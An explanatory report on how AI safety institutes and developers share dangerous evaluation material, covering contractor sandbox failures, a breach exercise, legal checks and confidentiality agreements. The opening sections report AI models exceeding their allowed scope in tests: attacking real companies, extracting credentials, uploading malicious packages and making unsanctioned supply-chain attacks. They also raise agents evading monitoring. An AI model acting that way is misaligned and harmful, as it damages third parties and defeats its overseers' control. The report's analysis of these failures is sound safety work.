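- It had reassessed the design of its evaluations and their environments. Some of the July agents had received a faulty prompt that led them to believe they could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope, so the institute had also promised to check that tasks were solvable.

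The institute called this the first phase of a longer programme. It could resume most, but not all, of its evaluations. It had also said in August that METR would conduct an independent review, although the two were still settling the review's scope.

The changes address the right weaknesses because they no longer rely on the model to stay within the limits of its task. Relying on this was becoming riskier. Three days earlier, UK AISI had reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. The institute still needs to find out whether its new monitoring can catch an agent trying to avoid it.

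### When a contractor makes the mistake

A sender that checks only the main recipient can miss a weakness at a contractor. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, works for several large developers. In *Addressing Recent Incidents* (2026), Irregular acknowledged that it had unintentionally left internet access available in some test environments, and that some models had then attacked real systems.

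The incidents took place in May, according to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Irregular told the developers in late July, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google then made separate announcements over seven weeks. Google was last, confirming in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems. The failures had looked unrelated to the public, but Irregular confirmed that they were all part of the same issue.

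Models in these tests were told that they had no internet access. TechRadar's article, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale for rating sandboxes on which 0 means nothing enforces a limit and 1 means the software inside can ignore the limit. An instruction like this in a prompt would score no higher than 1. Rather than rely on it, the contractor should try to reach an outside address from the test machine before each run, and cancel the run if the connection succeeds.

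Anthropic has given the most detail. Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six that had compromised three organisations. In four of those runs, the fictional company in Irregular's exercise had the same name as a real one. Claude found the real company's website, extracted login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. In another run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

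The transcripts of such runs may contain an outside organisation's passwords or customer data, so whoever holds the transcripts needs to add that data to the inventory. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't detected the activity themselves, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. An evaluator therefore can't wait for victims to complain.

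Spot checks wouldn't have found the problem either. A random sample of 1,000 of Anthropic's runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including even one of the six:

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04

SC Media suggests asking evaluators whether they could identify, months later, which runs had used a faulty configuration. To do this, evaluators need to record the software version, the network settings and who approved them for each run. With such records, Irregular's clients could have searched for the affected environment first instead of reading everything.

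*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying that there were "no current open issues". Two days later, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company wouldn't say whether the fault had affected other clients. Google's announcement the following month showed why the question mattered. In its published review, Irregular argued that the cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from one test scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause doesn't make them a single incident. He is right where breach notices are concerned, because each organisation that a model attacked has to check its own systems, whatever the number of causes.

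Johnson's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (2026) reports that Irregular blamed human oversight and said models need internet access for a full test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) is stricter about training. It argues that developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access, and describes cutting whole computing clusters off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, to test the barriers. The two positions are compatible, since an evaluation may need tools that training doesn't. But an evaluator can often download the tools in advance or copy the necessary websites into a closed network, and should open a live connection only when neither would work.

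None of these accounts reports that Irregular leaked a developer's material. The documents that Scale AI left open are closer to such a leak, although the reporting didn't establish that anyone had misused them. In November 2025, OpenAI announced that an attacker had stolen names, email addresses and other account details of some of its business customers from Mixpanel, which analysed its website traffic. The stolen data did not include conversations or passwords. These cases suggest that a leak through a contractor is more likely to start with a carelessly shared file or a routine business service than with an elaborate attack on a test environment.

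### A breach exercise

Suppose an institute holds 3,000 records of dangerous model responses supplied by a developer. Its system shows that one reviewer has two open sessions, one of them from a foreign IP address. The reviewer is in the office and knows nothing about the foreign session.

ASD (2025) describes a real case that began in a similar way. In November 2023, staff at an Australian disability support provider noticed an unauthorised session from a foreign address. The attacker had exploited a flaw that could bypass multi-factor authentication, the second check at login. Within 75 minutes the staff had blocked certain overseas addresses. In the exercise, the institute should change the reviewer's password and end all of their sessions, because an intruder who has taken over a session may not need to log in again. It should also save the logs before anyone restarts or cleans the machines.

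| Log | What it settles | Finding in the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins | How long the intruder had access | From 22:40 on Saturday to 09:25 on Monday |
| Files opened, by session | Which records the intruder opened | The account opened 460 records, including 60 in the reviewer's own session, which leaves 400 |
| Release of encryption keys | How many records the intruder could have read | Keys for five batches of 100 |
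| Network traffic | How much data left | 90 MB, to an unknown address |
| Account changes | Whether the intruder can get back in | No new accounts, passwords or sharing links |

The logs need to identify the session as well as the account, or the institute couldn't separate the intruder's 400 records from the reviewer's 60. The key log comes from a different system, so it provides a check on the file log. Even if the intruder hid some activity from the file log, the total could not exceed 500 records, as long as the key log is sound.

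Network traffic gives a much weaker limit on how many records were taken. At 200 KB each, 400 records come to 80 MB, which is consistent with the 90 MB that left the network. But if the intruder compressed each record to 50 KB before sending it, 90 MB would be enough for 1,800 records. An institute with only the network log would have to assume a loss far larger than 400 records.

The institute should telephone the developer's contact within a few hours of discovering a breach, even if it is still counting the records that were opened. A first message could be: "Someone has used a reviewer's account since Saturday night. We think they opened about 400 of your records, and we'll send the list today." The developer can then start with the most dangerous jailbreaks. The institute should tell its national cyber agency the same day, and agree with the developer how to warn other companies whose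 models have the same flaw. If the records contain personal data, British and European law normally gives an organisation 72 hours from learning of a breach to notify the data-protection regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The organisation may also need to tell the people in the records.

Before the end of the first day, the institute should send the identifying numbers of the 400 records and of the other 100 that the intruder could have read. The records' grades matter more than the total. If experts had rated 300 of the 3,000 answers as usable, 400 records chosen at random would include about 40 of them, but an intruder who sorted the records by grade could have taken all 300.

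The developer can repair the jailbreaks, and the institute can replace the exposed test questions. Retiring all 500 records would reduce statistical precision only slightly, because the highest plausible miss rate for a classifier that had no misses in the test would rise from 0.1% to 0.12%. If some of the remaining questions are rewordings of the stolen ones, the institute should retire those too.

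Neither organisation can get back text that an intruder has copied. The intruder can keep any working instructions for years or pass them on, whatever the developer fixes. If the records included customers' conversations, those customers have permanently lost control over who reads them.

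## Checking that the material may lawfully be sent and held

A recipient can meet every security condition and still break the law by accepting a file, so the parties should finish the legal checks before any transfer. The order of the checks matters because most of them require somebody to read the records. A careful lawyer checks first for content that is illegal even to hold, then for weapons information that only some people may read, then for personal data. Competition law comes last because it matters mainly when a rival may learn something from the exchange. The parties can roughly sort most files before anyone opens them, using an automatic scan and a note of each record's origin.

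### Content that is illegal to hold

Making, possessing or sharing child sexual abuse images is a crime in Britain, even if the images are made by AI, as the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms. A tester who asks an image model for such a picture to see whether it refuses may therefore commit an offence if the model produces one. Home Office minister Lord Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the law blocked companies from such testing or exposed them to significant legal risk, so developers couldn't tell when their safeguards had failed.

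The new Act lets ministers make regulations giving authorised testers a defence. According to Hanson, the power covers tests for child abuse images, advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images of people who haven't consented. The Act also makes it a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years, to possess image generators that offenders have optimised to produce abuse images, but ministers could let organisations hold them.

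But the Act does not itself protect any tester. A minister must first make regulations, which Parliament must approve under the procedure the UK government proposed, and then authorise the tester. The government promised "rigorous conditions" when it argued for the power, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only certain provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's guide, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). An institute should assume it has no defence until it has read regulations that are in force and holds an authorisation in its own name. It should also check that the authorisation covers sending an image to someone else, because a defence for running a test might not cover that.

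Since 29 June, section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made a company guilty of an offence if one of its senior managers commits it while acting within their authority. A manager who knowingly approves the transfer of an unlawful file could therefore make the company liable. The Act also lets ministers extend online-safety duties to AI services, including the duty to report child abuse content. Ministers must give Parliament a progress report or draft regulations by the end of 2026.

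American federal law bans possession of child sexual abuse images, including computer-generated ones indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. The main statutes contain no general exception for AI testing. Someone who finds fewer than three images has a defence if they promptly destroy the images or report them to law enforcement, without keeping them or showing them to anyone else. Online providers that learn of apparent abuse images on their services must report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and preserve the reported material for a year.

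Text can be illegal to hold as well. Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, unless the holder has a reasonable excuse. A transcript with working bomb instructions could easily qualify. Academic research can be a reasonable excuse, and testing for a government institute probably is one too. The tester should still write down the reason before the file arrives. The United States has no general ban on possessing such text. Its law on weapons instructions applies to people who distribute them intending or knowing that someone will use them for violence.

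The usual solution is to send no images. The developer isolates them, limits access to a few trained staff, makes any required report, and tells the institute how many there were and which model version produced them. An institute that wants to measure the risk can test separately whether a model makes sexual images of adults and whether it makes ordinary images of children. A model that can do both can probably combine them, but this approach, like other proxy tests, doesn't test the model's safeguards.

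### Weapons information

Three sets of American rules can apply to a transcript about weapons, and they differ in whether it matters who wrote it.

**Classified information.** Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it. A transcript that a developer produces alone is therefore usually not classified, but this can change once officials take part. If an official puts a classified detail in a prompt, the transcript is classified even if the model refuses to answer.

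Grades need the same care. Suppose a model guesses ten different answers to a question about a weapon, and a government expert marks the seventh as correct. The answers may be harmless without the mark, which could be the only secret in the file. The institute can keep such grades on its classified system and send the developer a broader result, such as "the model needs stronger safeguards on this subject".

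The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, or the production of the nuclear material they need, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the definition applies no matter who wrote it and whether or not anyone has marked it as classified.

The best-known test of this rule came in 1979, when the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no appeal court decided whether the order was constitutional.

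A language model could produce a similar document by combining public facts or filling a gap between them. Its output could then be Restricted Data even if nobody involved had seen classified information. A developer that suspects this should stop copying the record, keep it off email and ask the Department of Energy how to deliver it for review, without describing the contents over an ordinary phone line. It shouldn't send the record to UK AISI in the meantime. The United States shares nuclear weapons information with Britain through government channels under a 1958 treaty.

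**Export controls** cover technical information as well as goods. The Commerce Department controls technology with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department controls most military technology. Emailing controlled information to London is an export. So is letting a foreign national read it inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco is an Indian citizen on a work visa. If she opens a transcript with controlled details of how to produce a dangerous pathogen, the law treats this as an export to India, and her employer may need a licence even though the file never left the building. The rule would not apply if she had a green card. For someone with more than one nationality, the Commerce Department's rules are based on the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the State Department's rules count every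 citizenship the person has held.

Both sets of rules exclude information that is already public, so they probably don't apply to most of what a model repeats from its training data. A correct step that the model worked out and nobody had published is harder to classify. The law has no exception for text written by a machine, so the sender can't assume that the step is exempt because all the training data was public. The developer's reviewers may not know whether a step is new, or even correct, and an expert who could tell them may need permission to read it.

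A specialist usually classifies the information, which means identifying which control applies, and then lists who may read it. Many controlled items can go to Britain without a licence. Encryption protects a file in transit, but showing its contents to a foreign national still counts as a release. American controls can continue to apply after the file arrives, so UK AISI may need US permission to pass it to an ally. UK AISI has to check British and EU controls separately. These apply mainly when technology leaves the UK or EU, including by email.

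### Personal data in Britain and the EU

British and EU data protection laws derive from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They cover information about anyone who could reasonably be identified, and can apply to an American developer that offers its service to people in Britain or the EU.

Removing names often does not make a conversation anonymous. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes an investigation in which US agents knew a suspect only by an online username. He had told an undercover agent about two unusual prompts he had given ChatGPT, one asking what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In September 2025, the agents obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the account from this prompt and the response. If an institute received the same conversation without a name, the text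 could still help identify him.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that coded data can be personal for a sender that holds the key, but not for a recipient that cannot realistically identify anyone. The ruling could spare an institute some duties, but the developer would still have to tell its users who might receive their data.

Both sides need a legal ground for using personal data. A public institute will normally rely on a task that the law gives it, which in Britain can include the functions of a government department. Since February 2026, British law has allowed a developer to disclose necessary data without weighing its interests against the user's, if a public body states in its request that it needs the data for such a task.

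Data protection law requires a further justification for sending or holding information about a person's health, religion, politics or sex life. Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are poisonous and mentions that he is being treated for depression. An institute studying the safeguard needs the question and the answer, but not the diagnosis. The law also requires the developer to leave out what the recipient doesn't need, which in this case removes the most sensitive part.

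Sending personal data abroad requires a separate check. The EU treats Britain's data protection as adequate, so data can move there fairly freely. The EU's arrangement with the United States covers companies that have joined it but not federal agencies, so a developer's Irish office would need another legal route to send chats to the American institute.

Institutes and developers can avoid these questions in most exchanges by using conversations that testers wrote. Where behaviour in real use matters, the institute can ask for totals, or the developer can run the institute's code on users' chats and send back only the results. Activations from those chats need the same care as their text.

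### What American companies may volunteer

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect messages that people leave with a service provider. The Act, as published by the legal database Justia, prohibits certain providers from knowingly disclosing the contents of communications to "any person or entity". It also separately bars them from giving customer records, such as names and login times, to an American government body.

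The Act's ban on disclosing contents applies to disclosures to both UK AISI and the American institute, since each is an entity. Its ban on disclosing customer records applies only to disclosures to governmental entities, which the Act defines as US federal, state or local bodies, so it covers the American institute but not UK AISI. A developer might therefore be free under the Act to tell only UK AISI when a user logged in, though British data protection law could still prevent it.

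Under the Act's exceptions, a provider can disclose contents with the user's consent, to protect its own rights or property, or in an emergency that threatens someone's life. The exception for rights or property could cover evidence of an attack on the provider itself. None of these exceptions covers safety research in general.

Whether the Act applies to chatbots is unsettled. It covers "electronic communication services", which let people send and receive messages, and "remote computing services", which store or process data for the public. Lawfare notes that Congress defined both broadly so the law would last.

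In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that AI companies fall into at least one of the Act's categories and that prompts and responses both count as contents. Courts have long treated exchanges between a person and a website as communications, even though only a computer answers. She also notes that the agent who sought the OpenAI warrant cited the Act, but concedes that he may have reused a template. A panel of lawyers in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots.

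Developers could counter that part of the definition of protected contents doesn't cover them. That part applies only if the provider isn't authorised to access the contents for purposes other than storage or processing, and a company whose terms let it train models on users' chats arguably has such authorisation. In 2024, a California appeal court accepted a similar argument about Snap and Meta, but the state's Supreme Court then agreed to review the case. Even if the argument succeeds, a company might still qualify as an electronic communication service. Pervaiz (2026), who examines how the Act applies to AI, notes that the same definitions affect surveillance and international evidence laws, so a court that narrowed them for chatbots could change much more than safety testing.

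The Act's text better supports Pfefferkorn's argument, and a developer that wrongly assumes the Act doesn't apply could face lawsuits from its users. The developer should therefore ask users for consent or leave real conversations out of what it shares. An institute can easily get consent to share its own testers' transcripts, because the testers are the users.

### Searching at the government's request

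The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It does not normally restrict a private company, but it can if the company acts as the government's agent. Courts usually ask whether officials knew of and encouraged the search, and whether the company had its own purpose for searching.

Suppose a developer scans its chats for biological misuse because it wants to ban dangerous users. It designed the scan and would run it without a government request, so this is probably a private search. Then the American institute sends a list of 40 chemical names and asks for every conversation that mentions one. If the developer agrees, a court could well treat the search as the government's, even though institute staff aren't police, because the Fourth Amendment applies to other officials too.

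The answer also depends on whether users have a protected expectation of privacy in their chats, which federal courts had not decided by May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that customers had no such expectation in records kept by their bank. In 2018 it declined to extend this reasoning to 127 days of location data from a suspect's phone, because people can hardly avoid carrying phones and the data reveals much about their lives. Chat histories can be just as revealing, but people choose to type them. Lawyers at Perkins Coie add that a user's privacy claim may be weaker if outside plug-ins also receive the chat.

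Pfefferkorn also discusses *Chatrie v. United States*, a Supreme Court case about warrants for the location data of everyone near a crime. Writing shortly before the Court heard it, she doubted that any result would settle the question for AI companies.

The safest course is for the developer to decide what to search for, record its own reasons, and keep officials out of the choice of accounts. The institute can describe a general risk, such as a new way of disguising questions about toxins, and ask how often the developer sees it. If officials want a particular person's conversations, they should get a warrant. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives users' content to law enforcement.

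### What rival companies may exchange

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, prohibits rivals from coordinating when they should be competing. Exchanging information can be enough to break this law. If two developers tell each other what they will charge next year, each can raise its price with less fear of losing customers, even without a formal agreement. Under European guidance, a single disclosure by one company can be unlawful if a rival accepts it.

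Safety information is usually less risky because it doesn't help a company predict its rivals' commercial decisions. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, partly because such information is usually technical. A jailbreak is similar, since a company can't work out a rival's prices from knowing that a certain string of characters defeats the rival's safeguards.

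| Information | What a rival could do with it | Safer form |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak and its repair | Fix its own model | The attack, without customer names or product plans |
| A dangerous ability in an unreleased model | Judge how strong the next product will be | A description of the ability, without the model's name or score |
| Start date and compute of a training run | Estimate the launch date and cost | Nothing to rivals; the full notice to the institute |
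| Prices or release dates | Plan its own prices or launch around them | Nothing |

An institute can cause trouble by passing one company's information to another. If it receives training-start notices from two developers and tells one of them that testers will be busy in September "with another large model", it discloses a rival's timetable. It should offer each developer a test date without explaining why other dates are unavailable.

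Agreeing on a response is legally riskier than sharing a finding. Two developers who learn of a dangerous ability can each decide independently to delay their models, but if they agree to delay, they limit what customers can buy, and their good reasons may not be a sufficient defence. The companies should leave release decisions out of safety meetings, have a lawyer approve the agenda, and restrict how recipients use the material, as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement between developers does.

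#### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

This Act gives American companies stronger protection when they share "cyber threat indicators", such as a newly found software flaw or the address of an attacking computer, or measures to defend against them. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains that the Act limits the companies' liability, preserves legal privilege and exempts the information from freedom-of-information requests. The Act also exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange this material for cybersecurity. Before sharing, they must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat.

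The Act probably covers only some jailbreaks. An attack that makes an AI agent reveal a customer's password should qualify because it threatens the security of a computer system, but one that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen may not, because no system or data has been compromised. Liability protection for electronic reports to the federal government also generally requires using a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, so emailing the American institute may not be enough.

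The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November. After two more short extensions, it was due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). A defence bill passed by the House of Representatives would extend it to 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In July, a Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed by 50 votes to 46, short of the required 60. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, would accept a long renewal only if it included a provision on speech.

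A company should therefore check the Act's status on the day it sends anything. When the Act lapsed, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained that companies could still share information with the government, but that the Act protected only material they had shared before the lapse. A contract can replace some of these protections, for example with a promise of confidentiality, but two companies can't exempt themselves from antitrust law.

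### One mixed file through every check

Suppose an American developer has 1,000 records of dangerous responses and wants to send them to UK AISI and the American institute. Fifty are real user chats, 20 may contain weapons detail and five may be illegal images. Three of those 20 are also user chats, so 72 records need special attention. The outcomes below are invented.

| Check | Decision | Records ready for UK AISI | Records ready for the American institute |
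|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Hold back all 5 images | 995 | 995 |
| Weapons | Clear 12, send 6 only to the American institute for now, hold back 2 | 987 | 993 |
| Personal data | Replace 41 chats, send 4 with consent, hold back 5 | 982 | 988 |
| Competition | Send rivals one jailbreak separately | 982 | 988 |

The developer isolates the five images before anyone else looks through the file. It can't rely on the American defence for people who find fewer than three images, so it calls a specialist lawyer and reports any apparent abuse images straight away. It doesn't send a copy to either institute. UK AISI might later get an authorisation under the British testing defence, but that wouldn't make it lawful for the developer to send the images from the United States.

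A reviewer who is allowed to see controlled information then reads the 20 weapons records. Twelve repeat published material. UK AISI can receive these once it has recorded why it needs them, because some may count as terrorist information. Six contain technology that may need an export licence before it can be sent to Britain, but the American institute can have them now if it limits who reads them. The last two describe part of a nuclear weapon, and the developer holds them until the Department of Energy decides whether they are Restricted Data.

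Testers write new prompts that reproduce 41 of the 50 failures, including the three that also involve weapons, so the developer doesn't need to send the original chats for those. The weapons reviewer checks those three again, because the model's new answers may contain details that the old ones lacked, and clears them. The developer asks the other nine users for permission to send their chats to the two named institutes. Four agree, and the developer removes anything about other people before sending their chats.

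Neither institute competes with the developer, so the competition check removes nothing from their copies. Thirty of the records use the same jailbreak, which probably works on rival models too, so the developer sends its rivals the attack with a harmless example. It leaves out the answers, the test dates and the name of the unreleased model. The developer doesn't rely on the 2015 Act to protect this exchange, because the jailbreak makes a chatbot give dangerous advice without breaking into a computer system.

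UK AISI receives 982 records, but the 18 missing ones are not a random sample. If experts had given the highest harm grade to 40 of the original 1,000, including the five images and the eight weapons records, the proportion with that grade would fall from 4% to about 2.7% in UK AISI's copy. The developer should tell the institute how many records it held back under each check and, if it can do so safely, what grades they had. It should also mark the 41 replacements, because a tester's prompt may succeed more or less often than the user's original.

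## Writing the agreement and keeping shared material confidential

After lawyers clear a file, the sender and recipient must still agree on what the recipient may do with it. They can use three kinds of agreement. A regulator with the necessary legal power can demand the file without an agreement.

| Form | Can a court enforce it? | What protects the secrets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding (MOU) | Usually not | General law on trade secrets and confidentiality | Either side can walk away |
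| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), between a US federal laboratory and an outside partner | Yes | A federal statute and the agreement itself | It needs a joint research project |
| Confidentiality contract | Yes | The contract | Damages don't make a leaked file secret again |
| Statutory demand | Yes, against the company | The law that created the power | The regulator can ask only for what the law allows |

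A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is quick to sign and easy to amend, which suits testing methods that change every few months. A court would judge whether it is binding by its wording, not its title. Britain's MOU with Google DeepMind is explicitly not legally binding.

The statute behind CRADAs forbids the laboratory from disclosing trade secrets that its partner brings to the project. The laboratory can also withhold some jointly produced results from freedom-of-information requests for up to five years. According to NIST, CAISI used a CRADA for its work with OpenMined but an MOU for its work with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. A CRADA would suit a dataset that an institute and a developer build together.

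A non-binding MOU leaves an American developer better protected than the institute. Federal officials who leak a company's trade secrets commit a crime, whatever the agreement contains, but that law doesn't apply to a developer's employee who passes the institute's secret test questions to the training team. So an institute should get a binding contract before it shares questions that would be hard to replace.

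### CAISI's agreements

The American institute signed MOUs with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to each company's major new models before and after release, joint research, and feedback on possible safety improvements. The institute planned to give this feedback in close collaboration with its British counterpart. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, noted that the full agreements were not public. The announcement also didn't define which findings would require action or set consequences for a company that ignored them.

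By May 2026, CAISI had renegotiated both agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced this and the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and other research. They also support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so a company apparently doesn't have to fix the problems CAISI finds.

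The announcement soon disappeared from the government's website. White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they finished an executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. But CAISI continued to test models, according to two sources cited in Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

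Most of the terms that a developer or an outside critic would want to compare are still unknown:

- whether any of the five agreements is binding, and how long each lasts
- whether a company can block or edit a published result
- which agencies can receive the material, beyond those that help with the tests
- who owns the transcripts, and when CAISI must delete them
- what CAISI and the companies changed in the renegotiation

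### The August 2026 framework

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 called for a separate voluntary framework for testing models before release, and the White House completed it by the deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) lists what the framework was meant to cover: confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, and limits on use and disclosure. These are sensible subjects for an agreement, but the White House decided to show the text only to participating companies.

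Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies review a model for up to 30 days, keeping it in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. The framework also limits employees' access during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If she is right, a developer that volunteers a model may have to stop using it internally for up to a month.

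It is also unclear which "trusted partners" get early access to the models and whether any foreign government qualifies. This matters for Britain now that the White House has asked companies to let US agencies test first. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer because they knew too little about the terms. Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or confirm that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's Sam Altman chose to confirm that his company had submitted Astra.

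### The clauses that matter

An institute and a developer writing their own agreement should cover at least nine subjects.

| Clause | What it should settle | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The test or decision the material is for | The institute uses a company's private jailbreak reports to rank developers |
| Permitted readers | Names or job titles, including contractors' staff | A contractor's grader reads files that the developer meant for officials |
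| Onward sharing | Who may receive a copy, and who must consent | A foreign ally gets results for an unreleased model |
| Ownership of findings | Who may reuse the prompts, transcripts and scores | The institute can't warn two other companies that a jailbreak works on their models |
| Publication | What the institute may publish, when, and who can object | The developer delays a bad result until it no longer matters |
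| Use in enforcement | When a regulator may see the material | Engineers leave out anything that could be used against the company |
| Retention | A deletion date, and what the institute may keep as evidence | The institute deletes its transcripts and can't defend its score a year later |
| Liability | Who pays after a leak, and which attacks the developer permits | Testers break computer-crime law by doing their job |
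| Withdrawal | The notice period, and which duties continue | A developer leaves after a bad result and claims that the institute can't publish it |

The clause on use in enforcement is probably the hardest to write. An institute can promise not to volunteer a developer's material to regulators, but it can't promise that they will never get it, because a court or Congress can demand documents from an American agency whatever the agency has agreed with a company. The clause should require the institute to warn the developer about such a demand if the law allows. It should also make an exception for evidence of serious crime or an immediate danger to life. Otherwise, a developer could try to keep a dangerous failure from regulators by reporting it to the institute in confidence.

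Even with a good liability clause, a developer might recover only a small part of its losses if a jailbreak or training plan leaks. American agencies generally can't promise to cover unlimited losses, because the Antideficiency Act stops them from committing money that Congress hasn't provided. Developers would do better to focus negotiations on the recipient's security.

The clause permitting attacks matters more to the institute. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, so the developer should list the systems that testers may attack and the methods they may use. The developer can only permit attacks on its own systems, so the clause is no defence if an agent reaches another company's server, as several did in 2026.

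### Whether outsiders can obtain the material

A journalist, a campaigner or a rival developer can ask a government for the material, whatever the agreement provides. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records unless an exemption applies. Four exemptions are most relevant:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret, such as a partner's trade secrets under a CRADA.
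- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside the government.
- Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and legal advice.

A training-start notice fits Exemption 4 well. Under a 2019 Supreme Court decision, the exemption protects commercial information at least where the company keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same, so the developer should get that promise in writing. The exemption allows the agency to withhold such information, and the Trade Secrets Act generally requires it to. An official who releases it without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. An agency that plans to release the notice normally has to tell the developer first, and the developer can sue to block the release.

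Transcripts from the institute's own tests are harder to classify, because government staff wrote the prompts and ran the model. The institute could argue that the responses reveal the company's confidential information. It might need a different exemption to withhold its own conclusions about a model.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy tested these rules by requesting the August framework, the terms of participation and the legal authority behind it. In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), it also asked the agencies to release any separable parts and provide an index of what they withheld. In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), it argued that the value of the records was "measured in weeks" because new models were already going through review. Ten days after the request, the cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days.

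Protect Democracy sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The lawsuit produced 132 pages within two weeks, but agencies had redacted almost everything in them (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October, the government refused to release any part of another 30 records, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

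The most detailed account of the refusal comes from a little-known website. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) breaks down the government's index:

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

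The government has a plausible case for withholding the messages, since it says the names came from companies' confidential customer lists. Its case for withholding the whole framework looks weaker. The executive order classified the benchmarks but not the framework, and in August a White House official defended keeping the framework private by saying that unclassified material didn't have to be broadcast. Officials may have classified it since then. It may instead contain classified thresholds, but officials could normally remove those and release the rest. For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which mainly protects threat information that companies supply, not rules that officials write. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

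Freedom-of-information law is a poor way to find out about a model before its release. Protect Democracy may eventually win, but the refusal alone took 12 weeks, long enough for two 30-day reviews and most of a third.

In Britain, a government department can refuse to release information that a company gave it in confidence if the company could successfully sue over the disclosure. This should protect a developer's training notice or internal documents. It generally doesn't protect reports that UK AISI writes itself, except for any confidential details they repeat. To withhold the rest of a report, the institute could argue that releasing it would harm commercial interests or national security, but it would also have to show that the public interest favours secrecy. Anything supplied by GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the National Cyber Security Centre, is exempt without a public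 interest test. A requester therefore has a better chance of getting UK AISI's conclusions, or the negotiated text of an agreement, than a developer's files.

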